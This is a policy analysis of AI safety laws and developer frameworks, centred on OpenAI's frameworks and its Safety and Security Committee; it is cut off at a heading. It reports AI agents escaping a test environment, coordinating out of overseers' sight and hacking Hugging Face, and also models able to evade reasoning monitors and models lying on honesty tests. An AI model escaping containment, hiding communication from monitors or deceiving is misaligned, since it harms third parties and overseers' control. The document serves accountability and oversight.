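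Laws that hold AI developers to their own safety frameworks are spreading. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus forming around this approach and lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Legislators like it partly because they do not have to predict which tests will suit next year's models. But it also gives developers a reason to promise less in their frameworks.

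### What the three sets of rules require

According to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, including thresholds for dangerous abilities, safeguards, the use of outside testers and the risks of models used inside the company. The law covers only catastrophic risks, meaning those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It therefore would not cover a chatbot that harms teenagers one at a time.

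When the developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. Every three months, it normally also sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use. It can change the framework at any time, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

New York copied most of this. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* goes slightly further by requiring developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, funded by developers, that can add reporting requirements. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final version dropped the outside audit and whistleblower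 protections included in earlier drafts.

The EU's code is voluntary, but the AI Act is binding. A developer that signs the code can use it to show that it obeys the Act, while one that refuses, as Meta did, must show this another way. The code leaves companies less freedom than the American laws because every signatory must assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. Signatories send their full framework to the European Commission's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary.

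| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; the framework duty applies only above $500 million in yearly revenue | The same, for models developed, released or operating in New York | Signatories with models that pose "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes above 10^25 operations |
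| What they must review | Catastrophic risks from release and internal use | The same | Systemic risks, including the four named ones, before release and afterwards |
| Outside audit | None; the framework must describe any use of third parties | None | No audit of compliance, but outside experts must usually help test the model |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |
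| Enforcer | The state attorney general | The state attorney general, with the new office overseeing reports | The European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duties from August 2, 2025; Commission enforcement from August 2, 2026 |

Neither American law requires an official to check routinely whether a developer followed its framework. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by an advocacy group, predicts that enforcement in California will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. The lack of routine checks makes whistleblower protection more important, but California's new protection covers only employees responsible for handling the most serious safety risks. Other staff keep their rights under older law.

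In July 2026, Illinois enacted a law that resembles the other two but also requires large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call this requirement a first among the states. The audits start in January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, and Congress could override the law before then. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a draft federal bill that would replace state AI laws but let the federal government stop the release of an unsafe model, a power that none of these states has.

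### The reward for promising less

A developer that promises in its framework to have outsiders test every model, but manages it for only nine out of ten, has broken its framework. One that promises to "consider" outside testing can do none and still comply, so a lawyer advising either developer would recommend that wording.

Anthropic's recent history suggests that this temptation is real. Gallagher describes that history in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which draws on monitoring by the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 and already had a detailed voluntary policy that tied specific safeguards to specific abilities. Just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate document to comply with it. Gallagher calls this document significantly thinner because it defines levels of risk without attaching binding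 safeguards to them.

In February 2026 Anthropic also weakened its voluntary policy, dropping its commitment to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds. SB 53 probably wasn't the cause, because the company had already moved its legal obligations into a separate document. Its chief scientist pointed to competitors that were racing ahead. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said the policy had created "enormous" pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities, though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. A binding framework would put the same pressure on the people who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

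Most frameworks were undemanding even before these laws applied. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 of them against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Aviation had decades to develop its methods, so a score close to 100% would be unrealistic for a young industry. The scores also measure only what companies wrote, and a developer may do more than its framework promises, but these laws can only require it to do what it promised.

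The American laws set a low minimum. A framework that skipped one of the ten topics would not comply, but a California developer has to describe its approach to outside testing, and "we use it when we think it would help" is arguably a description. New York requires the description to be "in detail", which should give an attorney general a better argument against wording like that.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

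OpenAI has had a *Preparedness Framework* since 2023. As of September 2026, its latest revision was from April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and named it as the company's official framework under SB 53. This document is also the public summary of the framework that OpenAI keeps under the EU code. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that follows OpenAI's restructuring, compared the two documents and called the new one "watered-down".

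| Provision | Preparedness Framework (2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| Models | Released models and those used inside the company | Released models that meet the legal definitions, and internal use "in some cases" |
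| Levels of danger | "High" and "critical" | Three tiers, but none yet for manipulation; most of those for loss of control are "exploratory" |
| Consequence of the top level | OpenAI halts development until it has set suitable safeguards | OpenAI does not release a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable; no explicit halt to development |
| Outside testers | OpenAI will work with them when it thinks deeper testing is warranted and feasible | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
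| Who judges the risk | An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses thresholds and safeguards | The same group makes recommendations, but the text does not give it these judgements |
| Changes | A review at least once a year | A yearly assessment; the legal department oversees updates, and a board committee sees material ones |

It is mostly fair to call OpenAI's newer framework "watered-down." It makes several duties optional and does not require specific safeguards at any tier. A model could move from tier 1 to tier 3 for cyberattacks without OpenAI having to add any specific safeguard, as long as the company judged the remaining risk acceptable.

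But the newer document is stronger in places. It covers manipulation and loss of control, which the older one does not track as separate categories. OpenAI must write down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what could make that reasoning fail. For its most capable models, it must decide every six months whether to update the report on their risks. It also commits to treating the results of a single round of testing as a minimum estimate of what a model can do, which is sensible because users often find abilities that testers missed.

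When OpenAI (2026) announced the new document, it said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. That may well be true of how its staff work. The difference between the two documents would matter if OpenAI rated a model critical and kept developing it without suitable safeguards. OpenAI would have broken its own policy, but the attorney general would struggle to show that it had broken the framework it named under SB 53. The state might still have a case if OpenAI had misled the public, because SB 53 separately bans materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, though it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

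### The Midas Project's allegations

The Midas Project has accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 several times in 2026. The first allegation concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February, before the newer framework existed. OpenAI rated the model "high" for cybersecurity. The Midas Project reads the Preparedness Framework as requiring models with that rating to have safeguards against misalignment, the risk that a model would work against its developer's intentions.

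OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It argued that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant the standard to apply only to models that could also act on their own over long periods. OpenAI had no robust way to test for that ability. According to Gallagher, two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

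A company can never really break its framework if its own later explanation settles what the framework means, even though the company is often the best source on what it meant. Courts have long experience interpreting contracts against the party that drafted them, and an attorney general could ask a court to read a safety framework the same way.

The later allegations concern the newer framework. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI published no risk tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. The published safety reports had no sections matching the framework's four categories. OpenAI instead assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity.

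OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance and that it shares its findings in its safety reports and frameworks. In its framework, OpenAI says it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and does not clearly promise to publish a tier for each model, which leaves it some discretion. It may have assigned tiers privately.

The Midas Project has a stronger argument under SB 53 than under the framework. The statute requires a summary of the assessments made under the framework, including their results. If OpenAI assigned tiers, they appear to be results that belonged in the summary. If it did not, it needs to explain why assigning them was impracticable for three releases in a row. A court might still decide that the assessments OpenAI published were sufficient, especially for cyberattacks, where the two frameworks overlap.

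The lack of a stated tier for loss of control is harder to defend. The framework puts a model in tier 2 if, among other things, it can reliably evade detection, including by people or systems reading its written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that models of this class could evade such monitoring under adversarial conditions, mostly when testers had told them to try, and that Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions. Both findings bear directly on the tier, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing them. But without a stated tier, a reader cannot tell whether OpenAI thinks Astra has reached tier 2 or how it weighed the two results.

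California's attorney general does not appear to have announced a finding on any of these allegations. Even if a court found three violations and imposed the maximum penalty for each, OpenAI would pay $3 million. The finding would probably matter more than the penalty, because every developer would learn from it how literally to take its own framework.

### New York City's audits of hiring software

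An older law, New York City's Local Law 144, shows what can happen when companies also decide whether a rule applies to them. The law, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks job applicants. Employers that use such software must have an independent auditor test it for bias by race and sex every year, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The law applies only if the software substantially assists or replaces human judgement, which the city's rules define as relying on its output alone, giving that output more weight than any other factor or using it to overrule people's conclusions.

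For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found 18 bias audits and 13 notices to applicants.

The 18 audits found among the 391 employers don't show how many employers broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website might not use hiring software, or might believe the law doesn't cover its software because recruiters make the real decisions. It might also have ignored the law, or commissioned an audit and withheld it because it disliked the result. Employers don't have to disclose which explanation applies, so applicants can't tell. Eighteen audits would mean 90% compliance if only 20 of the employers used a covered tool, but 9% if 200 did. Wright and colleagues call the absence of a posted audit "null compliance" because it is not evidence of a violation.

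The same discretion makes the published audits hard to interpret. Auditors calculate an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. A ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign in American discrimination cases. Nearly all the ratios Wright and colleagues found were above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have decided that the law did not apply to them and left their audits unpublished.

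The city did little to check whether companies complied. *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller's office, found that the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. Applicants who did not know that software had screened them were unlikely to complain about it, and operators at the city's helpline misdirected 75% of the auditors' test calls. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases, which they could not treat as definite because they faced the same uncertainty about which tools the law covered.

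SB 53 avoids much of this problem. It defines its scope by computing power and revenue, and only a handful of well-known companies are likely to meet both tests. Outsiders can make a reasonable estimate of the computing power used in a training run, though they cannot measure it directly. The statute also requires a state agency to recommend better definitions each year and to favor ones that people outside the company can verify.

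Companies regain this discretion when they have to classify a particular model. For example, Google had promised in its framework to run new evaluations for an update with "meaningful new capabilities". In February 2026 it released a version of its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that it had done further safety tests. A week after the Deep Think release, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Gallagher takes as a sign that Deep Think had been running on a new model. If that is right, an outsider looking for a missing evaluation in the first week would have seen only an upgrade to a model that Google had already assessed.

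Drafters should make companies state publicly whether they think a requirement applies to them. An employer could be required to file a short declaration each year saying whether it uses hiring software and why the law does or does not apply. A developer could be required to file one for each significant update it considers too small for a new assessment, explaining why. A false declaration would itself be a violation, and an enforcer could check some declarations at random.

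### What published rules make possible

Despite these weaknesses, this approach lets outsiders compare a company's conduct with its published framework. The Midas Project could identify the missing tiers only because OpenAI had published a document with four categories and three tiers. Before SB 53, the omission would have been a broken promise at worst, but now it is a possible legal violation that OpenAI has to answer with its lawyers involved.

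Precise promises are the easiest to check. In August 2025, xAI's framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test of honesty. A week later, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, arguing that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. The company's later Grok 4.1 Thinking lied 49% of the time, which might reflect real improvement or training aimed at the test. Without a numerical limit, outsiders could not have seen that the first model breached the framework or that the second came suspiciously close to doing so.

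Supporters also argue that nobody yet knows enough to write detailed rules. The American Enterprise Institute, in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, has argued that SB 53's lack of prescriptive rules is a strength. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, argue more modestly that the law will produce evidence for better laws later. They want California to build up its capacity to evaluate models and make sure it learns of serious incidents. This seems the most convincing defence of SB 53, but it depends on verification that the statute mostly doesn't provide for.

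OpenAI has asked for parts of the system to be stricter. In August 2026, it called for SB 53 to cover models still in training or testing, after its own models hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in an incident that the law's disclosure rules did not cover (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Two months earlier, it had proposed a federal law that would codify several state measures, including the Illinois bill, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. If Congress copied that bill in full, independent audits would become a national requirement. A company may support a federal law partly because one set of rules is easier to comply with than several.

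An audit would fix only part of the problem. An auditor could find out whether OpenAI assigned the tiers in its framework, which outsiders cannot do. But if a company promises little in its framework, the auditor will truthfully report that the company kept its promises. Gallagher suggests borrowing from financial accounting, where an independent board writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees the board. No such board exists for AI, and creating one would take years.

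A legislature could make smaller changes sooner. It could require developers to publish a result for every risk category named in their frameworks and to explain any omission. It could also make developers announce a weaker commitment 60 days before relying on it, so that a company could not rewrite a safeguard in the same week that a new model failed to meet it. Requiring the legal framework to be at least as strict as the company's internal policy could backfire, because the easiest way to comply would be to weaken the internal policy.

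## A worked case: OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee after one year

OpenAI also has a safety review that applies to no other developer. In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose its restructuring, on the condition that a committee of its nonprofit parent could still halt the release of a model. Over the following year, the committee's chair testified that the committee had twice formally asked for a delay. In the same period, OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's systems, and California sued OpenAI.

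### What the two states obtained

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. It later planned to end the nonprofit's oversight of its business. Attorneys general supervise charities, and OpenAI kept the nonprofit in control after California's Rob Bonta and Delaware's Kathy Jennings intervened. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, oversees OpenAI Group, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.

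The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains California's terms. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists many of the same commitments. California's main terms are these:

- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission. They may not weigh shareholders' financial interests or anything else.
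- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation. It oversees how the company develops and deploys models, and a contract gives it the right to approve the company's actions on safety and security.
- The committee can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, but can attend all its meetings and receives the safety information that the board receives.
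- The company must give the foundation the staff, technology and services it reasonably needs, free of charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides.
- Within a year, a second foundation director must serve only on the foundation's board.
- The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.
- Senior executives must be available to meet the Attorney General's office every quarter, and members of one of the foundation's committees twice a year.
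- The foundation must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the company's control or mission, and advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority.

The committee's power to overrule the thresholds is valuable because OpenAI writes them. A developer can comply with the new state laws by following a lenient safety framework, but this committee could still refuse a release that the framework allowed. The power is also more explicit than anything in the FTC's order against Meta.

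Other parts of the agreement are harder to judge because OpenAI has kept the details private. California's text defines the committee's authority by citing a resolution that the nonprofit's board passed in September 2024. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) noted within weeks that this resolution was not public. OpenAI has also not published the contract that gives the committee its approval right. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which decisions count as "safety and security" and need the committee's approval.

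The chair's right to information is also limited to what the company's board receives, so it does not cover problems that managers do not tell the board about. The committee could use the clause on staff and services to ask for more, but it would have to know what to ask about.

California can hire experts at the foundation's expense only to examine changes that require 21 days' notice, not to check whether the committee works. The agreement sets no penalty for a breach and sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco.

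### What the chair told a court

The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning, testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Not For Private Gain quotes the transcript, in which Kolter said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He also said other releases had slipped because the committee asked for more data before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back.

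Kolter was under oath and knows the committee's work better than almost anyone. He also had some reason to present it as effective. In the quoted testimony, he does not name the models or give the dates or lengths of the delays. The committee has had its powers since September 2024, so one or both delays may have come before the agreement with the states.

Managers may not have resisted because they respect the committee, or because it asked only for delays that barely disrupted their plans. Holding back a major product for two months against the chief executive's wishes would have been a much harder test. Two delays would also mean more if the committee had reviewed five releases rather than fifty.

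Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the same trial. When a lawyer asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, he answered that the company does the research and "ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain found this worrying. The lawyer had asked about research staff, so Taylor may have fairly described who employs the researchers. But the committee belongs to the foundation, and he did not mention the foundation's power to stop a release.

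The foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone on the foundation's staff supports the committee, whose members are all part-time directors. If the committee has no staff, it must rely largely on what the company's employees choose to show it. *OpenAI Report Card*, a web page by critics of the company, says that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams over roughly two years. If so, the committee has fewer specialists to ask.

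### The break-in at Hugging Face

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents running on its experimental models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out tasks with little human direction. About 700 agents took part in the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

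The preceding weeks reveal more about oversight than the attack does. Not For Private Gain pieced them together from OpenAI's statements and press reports:

- **May 12:** Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart began exchanging messages. A team noticed that month but did not understand the significance.
- **June 27:** Staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation, but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required".
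- **July 4:** Agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed cybersecurity evaluations on July 7.
- **July 16:** Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it. Only then did OpenAI realise that its own models were responsible.

OpenAI has software that monitors its models' written reasoning, but it acknowledged that this software did not run on the evaluations involved.

Staff could have alerted the committee in May, in June or after the server crashed. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether they did. If so, the committee either let the evaluations continue or asked for changes that proved inadequate. Otherwise, it lacked information about the kind of risk it exists to oversee. The committee may also have received an accurate summary of what staff believed at the time, which sounded reassuring because staff had misunderstood the problem.

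The incident also exposed a weakness in the committee's power to order a stop. The agreement gives the committee oversight of how OpenAI develops models, and "mitigation measures" is probably broad enough to include pausing a test. But the only drastic measure named in the agreement is halting a release, and OpenAI had not released these models. A committee that mainly holds a final review before launch would have reviewed them too late to prevent the incident.

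OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation, and on August 26 it published a technical report alongside an independent one by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. That month it also paused many training and testing jobs until they met a higher security standard. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, announced that Astra was the first model to reach the company's "critical" level for cybersecurity and would need stronger safeguards. These steps show that OpenAI can slow down, but not whether the committee ordered any of them.

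### A new director and a lawsuit

On September 9, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to the foundation's board but not to the company's. He became the second foundation-only director, nearly seven weeks before the deadline.

*OpenAI Report Card* suggests the appointment was a public relations move after the Hugging Face incident. The timing is consistent with that, and OpenAI had passed up an earlier chance in July, when it added two directors to both boards. But an appointment made for publicity can still put a capable critic on the board. OpenAI chose somebody who knew about AI safety, which the agreement did not require.

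California's text calls for "at least one current NFP director" to serve only on the nonprofit's board, which could mean someone who was already a director in October 2025. Delaware's summary requires two directors who are not on the company's board. Christiano qualifies under Delaware's version, and it would be odd for California to object to a new director who is more independent than the existing ones.

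By then California was investigating the Hugging Face incident. The state served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30. Two weeks later the FTC demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic.

California sued OpenAI on November 16. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of knowingly testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misleading the public about its precautions. Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and broke its internal policies. He also alleges that it answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

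Bonta says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to the complaint, as reported by Xinhua, OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 of these incidents.

Part of the gap could have an innocent explanation. An agent that briefly reaches a forbidden website and one that steals passwords might both count as a loss of control, and a company could reasonably publish only the serious cases. OpenAI might also have been checking some incidents before announcing them. But Bonta alleges that OpenAI refused to provide details of all the incidents it knew about, so outsiders cannot test either explanation. The number of these incidents that staff reported to the committee would be more useful for judging it than either of the two numbers behind the gap.

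OpenAI says the lawsuit unfairly singles it out. A spokesperson said every major AI lab had identified the same challenge (quoted in Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Not For Private Gain partly supports this, reporting that models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. But it argues that OpenAI's case was more serious because its agents coordinated with one another and broke through its defences, whereas the incidents at Anthropic and Meta came from test environments that an outside supplier had misconfigured.

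Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, quotes more of the reply, in which OpenAI says it has notified the affected organisations, strengthened safeguards across its research systems and created a process for disclosing similar behaviour. It also says it has worked constructively with Bonta's office and will continue to. The published reports are evidence for this account, because a company determined to hide the affair would be unlikely to commission an independent report. They do not show whether OpenAI met the investigators' requests, and in the quoted reply OpenAI does not address the figures of 80 and 27.

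On the day California sued, OpenAI also announced a programme of outside assessments. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the organisations that will examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The programme's rules cover most of the right topics (secure on-site work, conversations with employees, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication), but the programme is voluntary.

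### What the lawsuit does with the 2025 agreement

California sued under unfair competition and public nuisance law, and the complaint's introduction does not mention the 2025 commitments, so the case does not appear to be based on the agreement. Bonta could still use a broken commitment to support his claim that OpenAI misled the public, but he does not need to prove one to win.

California has practical reasons not to rely on the agreement. It would have to prove what was in directors' minds to show that they had weighed profit in a safety decision. A claim that the committee lacked resources would need proof that the foundation reasonably needed more. Even if California proved either claim, the agreement sets no fixed penalty.

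The unfair competition law allows civil penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each and held both defendants responsible, the penalties would total $400,000. The total could be far higher if the court counted each misled customer as a violation. California has also asked the court to order OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and to change how it tests models. The changes to testing could affect the company much more than the penalties.

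California could choose these laws because Bonta had preserved his other options. The agreement covers only its own subject, does not decide anyone's rights in other litigation, and expressly reserves the Attorney General's rights. An enforcer who had promised not to bring related cases might now have only the agreement to rely on.

California, but not Delaware, is suing both OpenAI and its foundation, the body California had counted on to supervise the company's safety decisions.

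OpenAI does not appear to have published the first annual report, which was the public's best chance to learn what the committee had done. Not For Private Gain found none by early September and expected one soon because the restructuring had closed in late October 2025. The agreement requires reports "at least annually" without naming a date, so OpenAI could argue that it has until the end of 2026.

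Bonta has since repeated his accusations. He told newsletter subscribers on November 22 that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The case has only just begun, and no court has ruled on his accusations.

### Twenty commitments, five confirmed

Not For Private Gain went through the agreements point by point in September 2026. Its authors are campaigners at Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, and they consider the restructuring a major loss for the public. They rated 20 commitments:

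| Rating | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | The headquarters stay in California; the committee can require safeguards and halt releases |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | The committee has a contractual approval right; executives meet the attorneys general |
| Partially compliant | 1 | OpenAI reduces risks to teenagers |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Directors consider only the mission on safety; the company gives the foundation enough resources; most of the company's directors are independent |
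| Uncertain or not yet due | 3 | The second foundation-only director; the annual report; three board committees of independent directors |

Christiano's appointment has since moved one of the last three into the first group.

The campaigners did not declare a definite breach of any commitment. That counts in OpenAI's favour, since they have good reason to look for one, but only slightly, because they could see so little. Four of the five commitments they confirmed concern the location of the headquarters, the foundation's shares and the wording of public documents. The fifth is the committee's stop power, and they could confirm that the committee had used it to delay something only because Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit.

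Two of the criticisms depend on judgement. The campaigners doubt the independence of directors whose other companies do business with OpenAI, and they say six of the foundation's ten directors at the time had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. But the agreement lets the company's own board decide who is independent, so OpenAI can comply with it while using a definition that its critics reject.

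The complaint about resources has a similar problem. *OpenAI Report Card* states that the agreement requires the foundation to staff and resource the committee properly. The clause only obliges the company to provide what the foundation reasonably requires, so if the foundation never asks for staff, the company can provide none without breaching it.

### The four tests applied

| Test | Documented | Alleged | Unknown |
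|---|---|---|---|
| The review still takes place | The committee exists, and Kolter described it reviewing models before release | Campaigners doubt that part-time directors can do the job | How often it meets and how many releases it has reviewed |
| It covers the intended decisions | Its remit includes development; OpenAI resumed evaluations after agents crashed a server | California says OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times and missed or ignored warnings | What staff told the committee before the attack |
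| It can change those decisions | Kolter testified to two formal requests for delay and no resistance | California says OpenAI put growth ahead of safety | Which models, how long the delays lasted and what changed |
| It outlasts supervision | The agreement has no end date, and ending it takes both sides' written consent | Nothing specific so far | Whether the committee's rights will survive a stock market listing |

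The committee passes the first test on the available evidence. Its chair has sworn that it delayed releases, which makes it hard to call the review hollow.

The second test raises the most concern. The committee's remit covers development, so the decisions to continue the evaluations in June and resume them in July fell within it. Those decisions may have seemed too routine for a board committee, since a large developer runs many tests. But by July 7, OpenAI knew that agents in these evaluations had crashed an internal server. A rule requiring OpenAI to report every confirmed escape from a test environment to the committee within a day would have caught this case without burdening directors with ordinary tests.

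On the third test, there is better evidence for the committee than for the reviews at Meta or X, because a named witness has described its interventions under oath. However, everything known about those interventions comes from him, and he runs the committee. OpenAI could easily strengthen the evidence by publishing the date, length and outcome of each delay, leaving out technical details that would help an attacker.

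The fourth test does not apply yet, because the supervision has no planned end. The nearest threat is OpenAI's stock market listing, which its finance chief expects in 2027 or sooner. The foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, and its board may decide to give them up. The foundation would have to notify California 21 days before consenting to a change of control. The agreement gives the state no veto, but Bonta could use that time to study the change and, if necessary, go to court.

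### Which features held and which look weak

The committee has kept its power to halt releases so far. The agreement grants this power explicitly, and Kolter's testimony suggests that managers took the committee's requests seriously. A vaguer right to be "consulted" would have given managers more room to go ahead despite the committee's objections.

The deadline for the second director also worked, whatever OpenAI's motives were. It had a date and a number, and anyone could check the result by reading a list of board members. The commitment to provide reasonable resources had neither, and after a year outsiders still cannot tell whether OpenAI has kept it. One example proves little, but this one fits other mandates, where specific duties were easier to enforce than general ones.

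Attorney General Bonta's other legal powers have mattered even more. The agreement entitled his office to regular meetings and timely information about OpenAI's operations, but he still had to issue subpoenas, which he says produced little. A lawsuit lets him ask a judge to order OpenAI to hand over documents. If his only power had been to enforce the agreement, he would have started with a much weaker case.

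The overlapping boards look like the most serious weakness in the design. Nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, and until Christiano arrived, every committee member except Kolter sat on both. One advantage is that directors who attend the company's meetings learn about its plans early. But the same people may approve a launch schedule as company directors and then have to decide, as committee members, whether the launch is safe enough.

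To address this, the agreement requires directors to ignore financial interests on safety matters and attend yearly training on their duties. It is hard to see how anyone could check whether directors are ignoring those interests. A director who approves a risky release could honestly believe that the mission requires OpenAI to stay ahead of less careful rivals, a view shareholders would also welcome.

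Company directors also face pressure from shareholders, who, according to Not For Private Gain, can remove them by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. Shareholders cannot remove Kolter and Christiano this way because neither sits on that board.

The foundation has a financial interest in the company. It held 26% when the restructuring closed, and it will receive more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this could bias the committee towards speed. The effect on individual directors may be small, since the shares belong to a charity and not to them. But the foundation hopes to give away billions of dollars, which gives it a legitimate reason to want the company to grow quickly.

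The overlap also weakens the clause on resources. The foundation's board has the final word in any dispute with the company over staff, but most of the people asking for the staff would also be on the board of the company that has to pay for them.

Part-time members are poorly suited to overseeing a developer whose agents can escape from a test and attack another company within days, though they might be enough for a committee that had good staff and reviewed one or two major launches a year. The committee needs a few full-time investigators who report to Kolter, can read incident logs without asking permission, and keep their jobs if they bring him bad news. The new outside assessors could do part of this work if they sent their findings directly to the committee.

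The secret terms should be the easiest weakness to fix. OpenAI could publish the 2024 resolution and the contract behind the approval right, after removing anything that would help a competitor or a hacker. Governance documents rarely contain much of that. Until OpenAI publishes them, the public and most employees cannot tell when someone has bypassed the committee, even if its members know what they can stop.

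California could ask for all of these changes if it settles the lawsuit. A court-approved settlement could require OpenAI to report each serious loss of control to the committee and the Attorney General at the same time, pay for the committee's own staff, and publish the committee's decisions by a fixed date each year. It could also state that the committee may pause training and internal tests. A judge could enforce those terms through contempt, which the 2025 agreement does not provide for.

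## Detecting a hollow review from outside

An outsider who suspects that a safety review has stopped working can rarely start with the review's files, because journalists and investors have no power to demand them and enforcers have too few staff to demand every company's. It makes sense to start with evidence that takes only time to gather, then compare the company's claims with what other people have found, and use compulsory demands only where doubts remain.

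Almost every sign of a hollow review also has an innocent explanation, and a company that knows what outsiders look for can make a hollow review look sound. One sign is therefore a reason to look further, and several that point the same way justify spending money to investigate.

### Public traces

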